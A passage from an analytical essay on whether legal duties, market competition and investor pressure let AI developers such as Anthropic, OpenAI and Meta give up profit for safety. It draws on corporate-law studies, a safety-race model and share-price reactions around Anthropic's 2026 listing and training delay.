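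Baker thinks his result supports corporate lawyers' earlier argument that a board can adopt a poison pill, a plan that dilutes a hostile bidder's stake, whenever it needs one, so other defenses add little. That argument applies less well to a law about whose interests directors may consider, but the statistical problem can affect studies of any law that states adopted at different times. Cremers and colleagues offer some protection against this problem. They matched each affected company with a similar one in a state without a statute, and found no significant difference in value between the two groups in the three years before adoption but a significant one in the three years after. Their 3.8% estimate is still best treated as tentative.

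### Pledges and new legal forms

The Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders was weaker than a statute because it did not change directors' duties. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whose chief executives had signed it whether their boards had approved the decision, and 47 of the 48 that replied said no. A chief executive who planned to spend stockholders' money differently would normally have asked the board first. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that the signatories had broken environmental and labor rules more often than comparable companies. Big companies attract more inspections, so the finding may overstate the signatories' misconduct, but it gives no sign that they were unusually careful before they signed.

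Bebchuk and colleagues also looked separately at the 16 buyouts from 2017 to 2019, the years of stakeholder talk surrounding the pledge, and found no more significant protection for stakeholders than before. Twitter had also said it was committed to people other than its stockholders before it agreed in 2022 to sell itself to Elon Musk. In a case study that JD Supra summarizes, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo argue that its leaders then looked after only the stockholders and themselves. Musk dismissed about half the staff soon after he took over. But Twitter was a Delaware corporation selling itself for cash, so the *Revlon* rule required its directors to seek the best price for stockholders. The case is evidence that such commitments do little when they conflict with that duty, but it can't show what the directors would have done if the law had left them free.

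PBC law does change directors' duty by requiring them to balance several interests, and investors have been willing to fund PBCs. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) counted more than $2.5 billion of early investment in PBCs, much of it from ordinary venture capital funds. This suggests that investors will back a company whose directors may put others first, but it is weaker evidence that they would tolerate a large sacrifice of profit. Venture investors have so much influence over a startup's board that they may have seen little risk of directors using this freedom against them.

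Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in February 2021, after about 99% of the votes cast were in favor. It defined its public benefit as making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs, which a successful software company would pursue anyway. In the financial year that ended just before the conversion, Veeva had revenue of about $1.5 billion and kept about 26% of it as operating profit. Four years later it had revenue of $2.7 billion and kept about 25%, although the margin had dipped in between. The new duty evidently didn't stop Veeva from making money, but there is no sign in these figures that the company gave up profit because of it.

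Companies also choose whether to become PBCs, so it is hard to tell whether the legal form changes their conduct. If a careful company converts and stays careful, its founders' values may explain both. A convincing case would be a PBC that openly accepted a large, lasting loss that its directors would have refused under the old duty, but Veeva's accounts show nothing similar.

### What happened when India ordered companies to spend

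India's Companies Act of 2013 went beyond permission and directed large companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first a company that spent less only had to explain why, but India later added penalties. The rule covered companies above a threshold for net worth, revenue or profit, so economists could compare companies just above a threshold with those just below.

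*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies covered by the rule significantly increased their social spending. The law changed behavior even when it only required an explanation. But large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back after the rule took effect.

Suppose the rule leads one company to cut its spending from 4% of profit to 2%, and another with the same profit to raise its spending from nothing to 2%. Their total spending hasn't changed. A company that gave 4% to stand out may have seen less point in it once everybody had to give. Others may have treated 2% as the government's view of what was enough.

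Stockholders expected the required spending to reduce profits. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated that the rule lowered share prices by an average of 4.1% at the companies it forced to spend. The command therefore seems to have made companies sacrifice profit, which the American statutes had not clearly done.

It also gave every large company in the country much the same obligation, so a company that complied didn't have to fear that a large domestic rival would save the money and undercut it. The experiment's success therefore doesn't prove that a new duty for a single company would work as well.

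### From ordinary companies to AI developers

The Indian rule is a poor model for AI safety partly because spending is easier to measure than caution. Two percent of Anthropic's estimated operating profit of $7.2 billion a year would be $144 million, about a fifth of the $0.7 billion sacrificed in the three-month delay. If the rule used reported net profit, Anthropic's huge accounting loss in 2026 might have reduced the required amount to zero. A developer could also spend the required amount on safety research and still release a dangerous model on schedule. The cuts by India's heavy givers suggest that if legislators set a low minimum for safety testing, the most careful developer might decide it had been doing too much.

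The American results also come mostly from companies whose investors could vote out the board, so pressure from investors may usually have stopped boards from giving up profit before the law did. The law is more likely to be the constraint when a founder can't be outvoted and the company earns enough to give some profit up. A different legal duty could therefore matter a great deal at Meta even if thousands of ordinary companies showed, on average, no sacrifice of profit. The American results can't settle this, because few of the companies covered by the statutes had both a founder in control and profits well above the competitive level.

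Directors of AI companies would also be asked to prevent a different kind of harm. The workers in a buyout faced a harm that was likely, soon and easy to understand, and directors still didn't bargain for them. An AI accident might kill people, which is a stronger reason to act, but it might never happen, and directors who want to release a model can always find an expert who considers the danger exaggerated. If directors ignored probable layoffs, they probably wouldn't give up billions of dollars over a 2% chance of disaster just because the law allows it. Founders who went into AI because it worried them may still respond differently from a board that is selling its company.

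The leading developers are too few and too different for anyone to repeat the statistical studies on them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas, where, according to Bebchuk and colleagues, the constituency statute lets directors consider society and the environment. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with different people in charge. If xAI released models faster than Anthropic, nobody could separate the law's effect from Musk's.

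## How much room competition leaves an AI developer

Investors cannot outvote Musk at xAI or Anthropic's founders, but even these founders can give up profit only if their companies have some to spare. Milton Friedman, the economist famous for arguing that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits, recognized this limit in 1962. According to a review on Jotwell, he discussed social responsibility in a chapter on monopoly, where he observed that managers in a fully competitive market have no room for it, while a monopoly's managers have rents (profits above the competitive level) and must choose what to do with them. Friedman considered monopoly fairly unimportant in the American economy, but *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (Roe, 2021) argues that rents have since grown, so more companies can now afford to serve people other than their stockholders.

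### What a company can spend without losing its customers

Roe's example is a steel mill. Each ton costs $600 in raw materials, $300 in labor and $100 for the capital tied up in the mill, so a mill with many competitors sells steel at $1,000. Suppose it agrees to a social program that adds $50 a ton. If it charges $1,050, customers buy elsewhere. If it keeps the price at $1,000 and pays less for materials or labor, suppliers and workers go elsewhere. If it takes the $50 from investors, they get half the usual return and won't fund new equipment. The mill shrinks and eventually closes, even if no law requires it to maximize profit. A mill without competitors might charge $1,120. It could pay for the same program out of its $120 in rents, keep $70, and still pay workers, suppliers and investors in full.

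A mill in a competitive market might survive until its furnaces wear out. An AI developer has less time because its products become outdated quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

A high price doesn't always mean that a company has rents. The mill's owners cannot get back the money they spent building it, so they would still sell if a powerful customer pushed the price down to $900. Campaigners could claim that $100 too, but then nobody would build the next mill. Similarly, a developer may earn far more from a finished model than it costs to run, and have nothing left after paying for its training. It could spend that margin on safety once, but would then struggle to pay for the next model.

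Even where a company earns rents, its stockholders may already have paid for them in the share price. Roe calculates that if a share brings in $120 a year in rents and investors want a 10% return, buyers will pay an extra $1,200 for it. If managers then spend the $120 on something else, those stockholders have a reason to object. The company can still raise new capital, because it can promise new investors the normal return.

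Roe collects a good deal of evidence that companies with rents share them. Bank wages fell after deregulation exposed American banks to more competition. Between 2005 and 2014, activists pressed more than 600 companies worldwide on environmental and social issues and succeeded more often at those with larger market shares. Much of the other research shows only that profitable companies score better on social responsibility, which could also mean that responsible conduct is profitable. The wage studies show more clearly who pays, but employees, unlike the people an AI model might harm, can bargain for a share of the rents.

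### Profits that may not last

Rents can also come from fierce competition. Roe describes winner-take-all markets, in which one company pulls ahead because it has a better product, a larger network of users or lower costs at a huge scale. While its lead lasts, the winner earns high profits and doesn't have to respond immediately to every competitor. Roe therefore expects it to have room for other aims, as an old-fashioned monopoly does.

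An AI developer in this position may have less room than its profits suggest, because it has to stay ahead of rivals to keep earning them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading developer earns $10 billion a year in rents and that a delay would cost it $1 billion in sales, which it could easily afford. But suppose the delay also raises the chance that a rival permanently takes its place from 10% to 25%, and that its position is worth $100 billion in future profits. The extra risk would cost it another $15 billion in expected profit, and this loss grows with the same rents that would pay for the delay.

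### Two developers deciding whether to wait

Competition can lead companies to release models early even when all of them would be better off waiting. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model and can either release it now or test it for three more months. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion from customers. If only one releases now, it takes $3 billion of business from the other. Each early release also adds a 2% chance of an accident that would cost each company $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion each. The accident hurts both because customers and governments may blame the whole industry. Anthropic warned investors of this danger, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

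| Expected profit (invented, in billions) | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $5, B $5 | A $1, B $7 |
| A releases now | A $7, B $1 | A $3, B $3 |

If B waits, A earns $7 billion by releasing now and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases now, A earns $3 billion by releasing too and only $1 billion by waiting. So A earns more by releasing now, whether or not B waits, and the same is true of B. Both release and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited.

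The result depends on how much business goes to the company that releases first. If only $0.5 billion moved, a company that released alone would earn $4.5 billion, less than it would earn by waiting, so neither would rush. Waiting could also become more attractive if the two developers faced this choice with every new model. Suppose each would permanently stop waiting once the other released early. The first to release early would then gain $2 billion once and lose $2 billion in every later round. Companies that expect many more rounds might therefore wait without a formal agreement of the kind that could raise antitrust problems. But each would have to see whether the other had waited, and a third developer that released early could undo this cooperation.

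### What happens with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

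Teams also differ from a single cautious planner in caring who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that value exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning without cutting safety, so each has less to lose by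 cutting it.

The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when skipping precautions would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution.

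Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and adding teams sometimes does too. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The model is more useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous than for estimating how dangerous the AI race is. It assumes one race with one winner, but AI companies release new systems every few months and can recover from falling behind. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. A team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the formulas predict.

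Its advice about secrecy is also hard to apply, because developers can test each other's released models and so know a lot about their rivals' recent capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that keeping this knowledge private would sometimes reduce the danger, but they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In the two-developer example, secrecy would prevent each company from checking that the other had waited.

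### The room developers had in 2026

A developer that could count on a long lead would have more room to wait, but no leading company could count on one in 2026. According to Yeni Şafak, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI nor Google had kept the best model for long. In June, when Anthropic seemed to be leading, Axios warned that the lead might not last, citing Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. thezvi thinks Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Claude Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145% to 45%. He then judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly ahead again, at least until OpenAI's next models.

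These changes show that a company can recover from a bad quarter, and Anthropic still grew by 45% in its bad one. A rival's temporary lead therefore need not put a company out of business. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that released nothing for three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a developer can delay a release. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. If a frontier developer delayed its next model by three months and open models kept improving at the same pace, open models would be about a month away from matching the new model when it came out. The Chinese company Moonshot already offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5.

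AI prices have fallen sharply. Morningstar, an investment research firm, puts the price of processing a fixed amount of text at 50 cents, down from $17 at the end of 2024. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. Developers' rents have not necessarily shrunk, since the cost of running models may have fallen too. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan expects that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing as fast as it has.

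Customers seem able to move only some of their work easily to another model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that customers spent there. Many customers evidently moved cheap, routine work to open models and kept paying much more for Claude when quality mattered. Developers on such a platform can probably switch more easily than a bank that has spent a year building its systems around one model, so most customers may leave more slowly than Vercel's figures suggest.

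It is hard to say whether Anthropic earns rents at all. Its third-quarter figures imply an operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors. A 10% return on that sum, the rate in Roe's example, would be about $14 billion a year, roughly twice the company's profit. But Anthropic had used up only about $9.4 billion of the money, and a 10% return on that amount would be less than $1 billion, which makes its rents look large. The second calculation overstates them, because the company will need much of the unspent money for computing.

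Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The commitments make it harder for the company to wait, because it has to keep growing to pay for them. Some of the money will go to rivals. NDTV Profit points out that the large cloud companies sell their own AI models and could favor them over Anthropic's when setting prices or allocating computing capacity.

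Alphabet and Meta have much more room than Anthropic because they can cover the cost of a delay with profits from advertising, while Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also control the votes, so the first limit these companies reach may be their legal duty to stockholders, which is stricter than Anthropic's. Alphabet's executives may still feel they cannot wait, for example if they fear that another company's AI will replace Google's search engine.

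### How rivalry enters safety policies

Some developers have made their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its main safety policy. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, the company replaced it with a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. In the race model, too, a leader has room to be careful only when it is well ahead.

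Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let other developers take the lead. But in the two-developer example, even if B releases early whatever A does, A still prevents one of the two early releases by waiting, at a loss of $2 billion. If an accident would also cost the public $300 billion, as in the earlier example of a three-month delay, waiting spares the public an expected $6 billion of harm. Anthropic's argument works if B would use its extra business to build more dangerous models, or if A would lose influence over how the industry treats safety. Both are plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep its customers could make the same argument.

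OpenAI adopted a narrower provision in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The revised policy said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

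This reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by refusing to give it. The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because a second model can cause its own accidents even if the first has already failed. Two developers that each adjusted to the other could also end up with weaker safeguards than either would have chosen alone. OpenAI's conditions make this outcome harder to reach, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

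Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that did not adopt similar ones. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against model theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Such warnings are weak evidence of how much competition limits the company, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

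As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the industry to join any slowdown. He adds that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. The plan could make safety work more difficult. According to CBS News, Anthropic admits that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

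In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of using talk of doom as marketing. In the two-developer example, a company that would gain if everyone waited but lose if it waited alone would make this proposal. A company that didn't want to slow down could also make it safely, as long as it expected others to refuse.

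Roe similarly concludes that in competitive industries, campaigners who want a costly change have to press the whole industry, so that every company bears the cost, as it would a tax. He suggests that large investment funds might coordinate this, because they own shares in all the competitors and gain little when one takes customers from another. He cites early evidence that industries with many such common owners score higher on social responsibility, especially industries that would otherwise be very competitive, though he is unsure whether the finding will hold up. In AI, these funds would have trouble forcing such a change, because founders control the votes at most of the listed developers and OpenAI is not yet listed.

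### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make companies more responsible. Roe cites Caroline Flammer, who found that domestic producers increased their social responsibility to set themselves apart when US tariff cuts exposed them to more foreign competition. Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló found that companies in more competitive industries could have high social responsibility scores, and took this as evidence that companies choose to act responsibly for strategic reasons. Another study in Roe's survey found that companies take on more social responsibility when their competitors do.

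These findings contradict the idea that competition always lowers standards, but they don't contradict Roe's argument about costs. He distinguishes companies that adopt a social purpose because it attracts customers from companies that use their rents to satisfy outside pressure. A steelmaker that spends $50 a ton on cleaner production can survive in a competitive market if customers will pay $1,050 for clean steel. In that case, the spending is an investment rather than a sacrifice of profit. The studies measure social responsibility in general, and they don't show that customers would cover the cost of a long delay to prevent harm to strangers.

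AI developers may benefit from caution in the same way, especially if they sell to businesses. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. A company that lets a model handle its accounts or write its software has good reason to pay more for one that makes few mistakes, protects confidential data and doesn't take actions nobody requested. Developers that test for these failures can win business from less careful rivals. But Anthropic's customers may have come mainly for Claude's ability to write code, and the revenue and spending figures don't show how much a reputation for safety contributed.

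Customers are most likely to reward restraint when they would suffer from a failure themselves and can tell which developer is more careful. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their models against theft, since it keeps rivals from getting their most valuable property for nothing. Neither incentive does much to prevent harm to outsiders. A hospital might pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its patients' records, but it has little reason to pay for three months of tests on whether the same model could help someone else build a weapon.

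## Whether the stock market disciplines founder-controlled companies

Investors who dislike Mark Zuckerberg's plans for Meta can do little except sell, because he controls the votes and can pay for those plans out of advertising profits. In 2022 they sold so heavily that the shares lost about 70% of their value between early February and late October. Zuckerberg then laid off thousands of employees, and the price recovered. If investors forced the layoffs, they could presumably also stop him from delaying a model for safety.

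### How a share price can reach a founder

The most obvious way a falling share price puts pressure on founders is by reducing their own wealth. Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta at the start of 2022, so he lost about $30 billion when the company's market value fell by about $230 billion in one day that February. But he remained one of the richest people in the world and kept all his votes. A founder who doesn't plan to sell and expects the price to recover can wait out the drop.

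Employees are less patient because many depend on selling their shares. Suppose Meta had promised an engineer shares worth $100,000 at the closing price of $323 on February 2, 2022. By October 27, when the stock closed at $98, those shares would have been worth about $30,000. To maintain the engineer's pay, Meta would have had to provide more than three times as many shares or make up the difference in cash.

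A low share price also makes acquisitions more expensive if the company pays with its own stock. A $10 billion purchase would have taken about 31 million Meta shares at the February price and 102 million at the October price, leaving existing stockholders, including the founder, with a smaller part of the company. Selling new shares to raise cash also reduces their part. Meta had little need to do that in 2022, when it spent about $28 billion buying back its own shares, which a lower price made cheaper. Anthropic has much larger commitments relative to its earnings, so a low price could hurt it more.

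### What Zuckerberg cut and what he kept

Investors had several reasons to sell Meta in February 2022. The company reported that Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and the immersive online worlds it calls the metaverse, had lost $10.2 billion in 2021. It also reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users and said Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in 2022. The shares fell 26% the next day, and nobody can say how much of that was due to the metaverse.

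Spending was more clearly the issue in October. On October 24 Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter telling Meta to cut its staff and investment. Two days later Meta said its expenses would rise from about $86 billion in 2022 to between $96 billion and $101 billion in 2023. It also reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 4% and profit had halved. The shares fell another 25%.

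Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, about 13% of the workforce, and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. He called 2023 the "year of efficiency", and Meta's shares nearly tripled that year.

| What Altimeter wanted | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Staff costs down by at least 20% | Reduced its workforce by 23% between September 2022 and the end of 2023 |
| Capital spending down from about $30 billion to $25 billion a year | Spent $28.1 billion in 2023 after planning $34 billion to $39 billion, then $39.2 billion in 2024 |
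| No more than $5 billion a year for the metaverse | Lost $16.1 billion on Reality Labs in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024 |

Zuckerberg laid off employees and, for a year, built fewer data centers, but he spent more on the project investors disliked most. Losses at the division running it kept rising and reached $19.2 billion in 2025.

Falling advertising revenue explains much of this, even without pressure from the share price. Meta's operating profit fell from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022. Zuckerberg told employees that he had hired too many people because he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. He had frozen most hiring in September, before Gerstner wrote. Amazon and Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, also cut thousands of jobs that winter. Meta's capital spending rose again once its revenue recovered, as one would expect if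 revenue had been the main constraint.

The second round of job cuts fits that explanation less well. By March 2023 Meta's shares had more than doubled from their November low, and revenue was starting to grow again. Investors had rewarded the first cuts, which gave Zuckerberg a reason to continue, though he said he had also found that a leaner company worked faster. Investors probably made the cuts deeper, but there is little sign that they made him give up anything he cared about.

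Zuckerberg did eventually cut the metaverse work, though no collapse in the share price forced him to. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering cuts of up to 30% to its metaverse budget, and the shares rose by more than 3%. The next month Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division. By then Zuckerberg had made AI his priority, and he used the savings for that project, which was also expensive. Investors had asked for the metaverse cuts in 2022, more than three years earlier.

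### Separating company news from the market

A fall in a company's shares may have nothing to do with the company, because most shares fall on a bad day. Economists use an event study to separate the two. They look at perhaps 200 earlier trading days and estimate how much the share usually moves when the market moves, a number called beta. Then they calculate what the share should have done on the day of the announcement and subtract this from what it did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

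abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero. Suppose Meta's beta was 1.3 in October 2022. The Nasdaq Composite, an index that includes most large technology companies, fell 1.6% on October 27, so Meta should have fallen about 2.1%. It fell 24.6%, leaving an abnormal return of about −22.5%. The last step is to compare this with Meta's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those are typically 2% or 3% in either direction, an abnormal return of −22.5% is almost certainly a response to news about Meta.

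Simply subtracting the Nasdaq's change, which assumes a beta of 1, gives a rough version of the same test for Meta's other announcements.

| First trading day after the news | Meta | Nasdaq | Difference, in points | Main spending news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2022 | −26.4% | −3.7% | −22.7 | $10.2 billion loss on Reality Labs in 2021 |
| October 27, 2022 | −24.6% | −1.6% | −23.0 | Much higher expenses planned for 2023 |
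| February 2, 2023 | +23.3% | +3.3% | +20.0 | Lower expenses and a $40 billion share buyback |
| April 25, 2024 | −10.6% | −0.6% | −10.0 | Capital spending plan raised to $35–40 billion, mainly for AI |
| October 30, 2025 | −11.3% | −1.6% | −9.7 | Much faster growth in spending expected in 2026 |
| January 29, 2026 | +10.4% | −0.7% | +11.1 | Capital spending of $115–135 billion planned for 2026 |

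The differences are too large for market movements to explain, but an event study can't show which part of an announcement investors reacted to. Meta publishes its revenue, profit and spending plans on the same afternoon, and its October 2025 results also included a tax charge of almost $16 billion.

Meta's shares rose in January 2026 even though the company planned to spend far more than the $72 billion it had spent in 2025. It had also forecast higher sales than analysts expected. Investors evidently accept enormous spending when they can see revenue growing with it.

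Investors had less influence over what Zuckerberg did next. When he presented the higher spending plan in April 2024, he warned them that Meta's shares had often been volatile while it was investing in a product that did not yet make money. The shares fell 10% the next day, but Meta was profitable and he kept to his plans. The company spent close to the top of its new range that year and nearly twice as much the year after. He had scaled back only in 2022, when the share price had collapsed and revenue was shrinking too.

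Alphabet, whose founders also control the votes, met a similar but milder reaction in July 2026 when it raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. According to TheWrap's *Alphabet's AI Costs Keep Spiraling Higher* (2026), the shares fell as much as 4% in after-hours trading, although investors had responded to earlier increases by buying. Revenue had beaten forecasts, which makes it more likely that spending caused the fall. But few people trade after hours, so prices then are a poor guide to what most investors think.

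Investors may have reacted less harshly to Alphabet than to Meta because Alphabet rents computing to other companies. Its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, so investors could see customers paying for some of the new data centers. Meta uses most of its computing itself and has to persuade investors that better AI will sell more advertisements.

### Which way the pressure pushes

In most of these episodes, investors objected to a company's attempt to develop AI faster. Developers need data centers to train more powerful models, so investors who make a founder build fewer of them may slow the AI race. None of the announcements concerned a delay for safety or a large increase in safety spending, so they are weak evidence that investors would punish a company for restraint.

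Safety spending is also a small part of what investors could press a company to cut. McRitchie's complaint against Meta cited safety spending of $5 billion in 2021, which is 4% of $125 billion, the middle of Meta's capital spending range for 2026. An investor who thinks Meta spends too much could save far more by pressing it to cancel data centers than by pressing it to dismiss the safety team.

But the same impatience could hurt safety once the data centers exist. Investors who have waited years for a return will want the company to sell what it has built, and delaying a finished model postpones revenue after the company has paid most of the costs. They may object less to a delay before training begins, since the company can also postpone some of its spending or use the computers to serve customers in the meantime. A founder who wanted to slow down would therefore probably meet less resistance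 from investors early in a model's development than just before its release.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted

Meta and Alphabet are poor tests of how investors treat caution because AI safety is a small part of what their shareholders are buying. Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, was a better test. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. Buyers still paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed their first day at about $97.17, up 17.1%, according to The Paypers (2026).

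The price investors were willing to pay for Anthropic fell in the weeks before the listing, but the reported reasons were financial. According to The Paypers, estimates of the company's value were as high as $2 trillion in early October. They dropped to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed prospective buyers on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, fell 6.4% on November 5.

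This demand doesn't prove that investors thought the warnings were false, since they may have treated them as the usual legal precautions or decided that the possible profits were worth the risk. If an AI accident wrecked the economy, it would also ruin people who owned no Anthropic stock, so investors couldn't protect themselves by refusing to buy the shares. The danger may therefore do little to lower the share price, even if investors take it seriously.

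Share price can also matter a great deal to a company that is raising money. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in its listing. At the first day's closing price, those shares would have raised about $13.9 billion more, nearly 20 times the $0.7 billion in profit it would give up in the hypothetical three-month delay. A company that wants to sell more shares later has good reason to care what investors think of it.

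Index funds buy a company's shares because it belongs to an index, whatever its safety policy. The research firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic put on offer, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). These funds won't sell because of a safety delay, and they can't outvote the founders over one.

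### A volatile first two weeks

Anthropic's shares moved so much after the listing that it is hard to identify a response to any particular piece of news.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17 | The main stock indexes fell |
| November 20 | Fell by more than 10%, to about $87 | The Nasdaq fell more than 3% |
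| November 24 | $82 before the market opened | Anthropic had missed a rally in AI shares the day before |
| November 27 | Closed at $91.88, up about 11% | Index funds were due to start buying |
| November 30 | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% | Anthropic announced a delay for safety |
| December 3 | Closed at $121.04, up 8.3% | Anthropic's place in the Nasdaq 100 was announced after the close |

The fall in Anthropic's shares on the second day had little to do with safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) describes a sell-off across the market, and a fund manager told The Korea Times that investors doubted the market rather than the company. They worried that AI spending would not pay off quickly enough. At about 40 times the past year's sales, Anthropic's share price already reflected expectations of years of rapid growth.

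*Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million, according to a filing published as the price was falling. Those figures imply about $83 a share, which supports the account in CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) that he sold to the underwriters at the offer price as part of the listing. The sale therefore probably doesn't reflect his view of the later fall. It was also small compared with the combined stake the founders kept, which was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price and would have been worth almost $220 billion at the close on December 3.

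### How investors responded to a delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls this the company's first major public decision about a model since its listing. The delay also tested whether investors would punish restraint, and the shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45.

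The broader market explains little of Anthropic's rise. The Nasdaq rose about 1.4%, and subtracting that leaves 14.5 points. Even if Anthropic usually moved three times as much as the index, more than 11 points would remain. But AI shares as a group did better than the Nasdaq. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Alphabet rose 7.35% after analysts praised its newest model, and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix each gained more than 6%.

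Anthropic was also too new for a proper event study. It had traded for only six days, which is not enough to estimate its beta or the size of its ordinary swings. The shares had risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, and had fallen by a similar amount ten days earlier. If the typical unexplained movement was 8% a day, for example, a remainder of 14.5% would be less than twice the usual size, which is too small to attribute confidently to any news.

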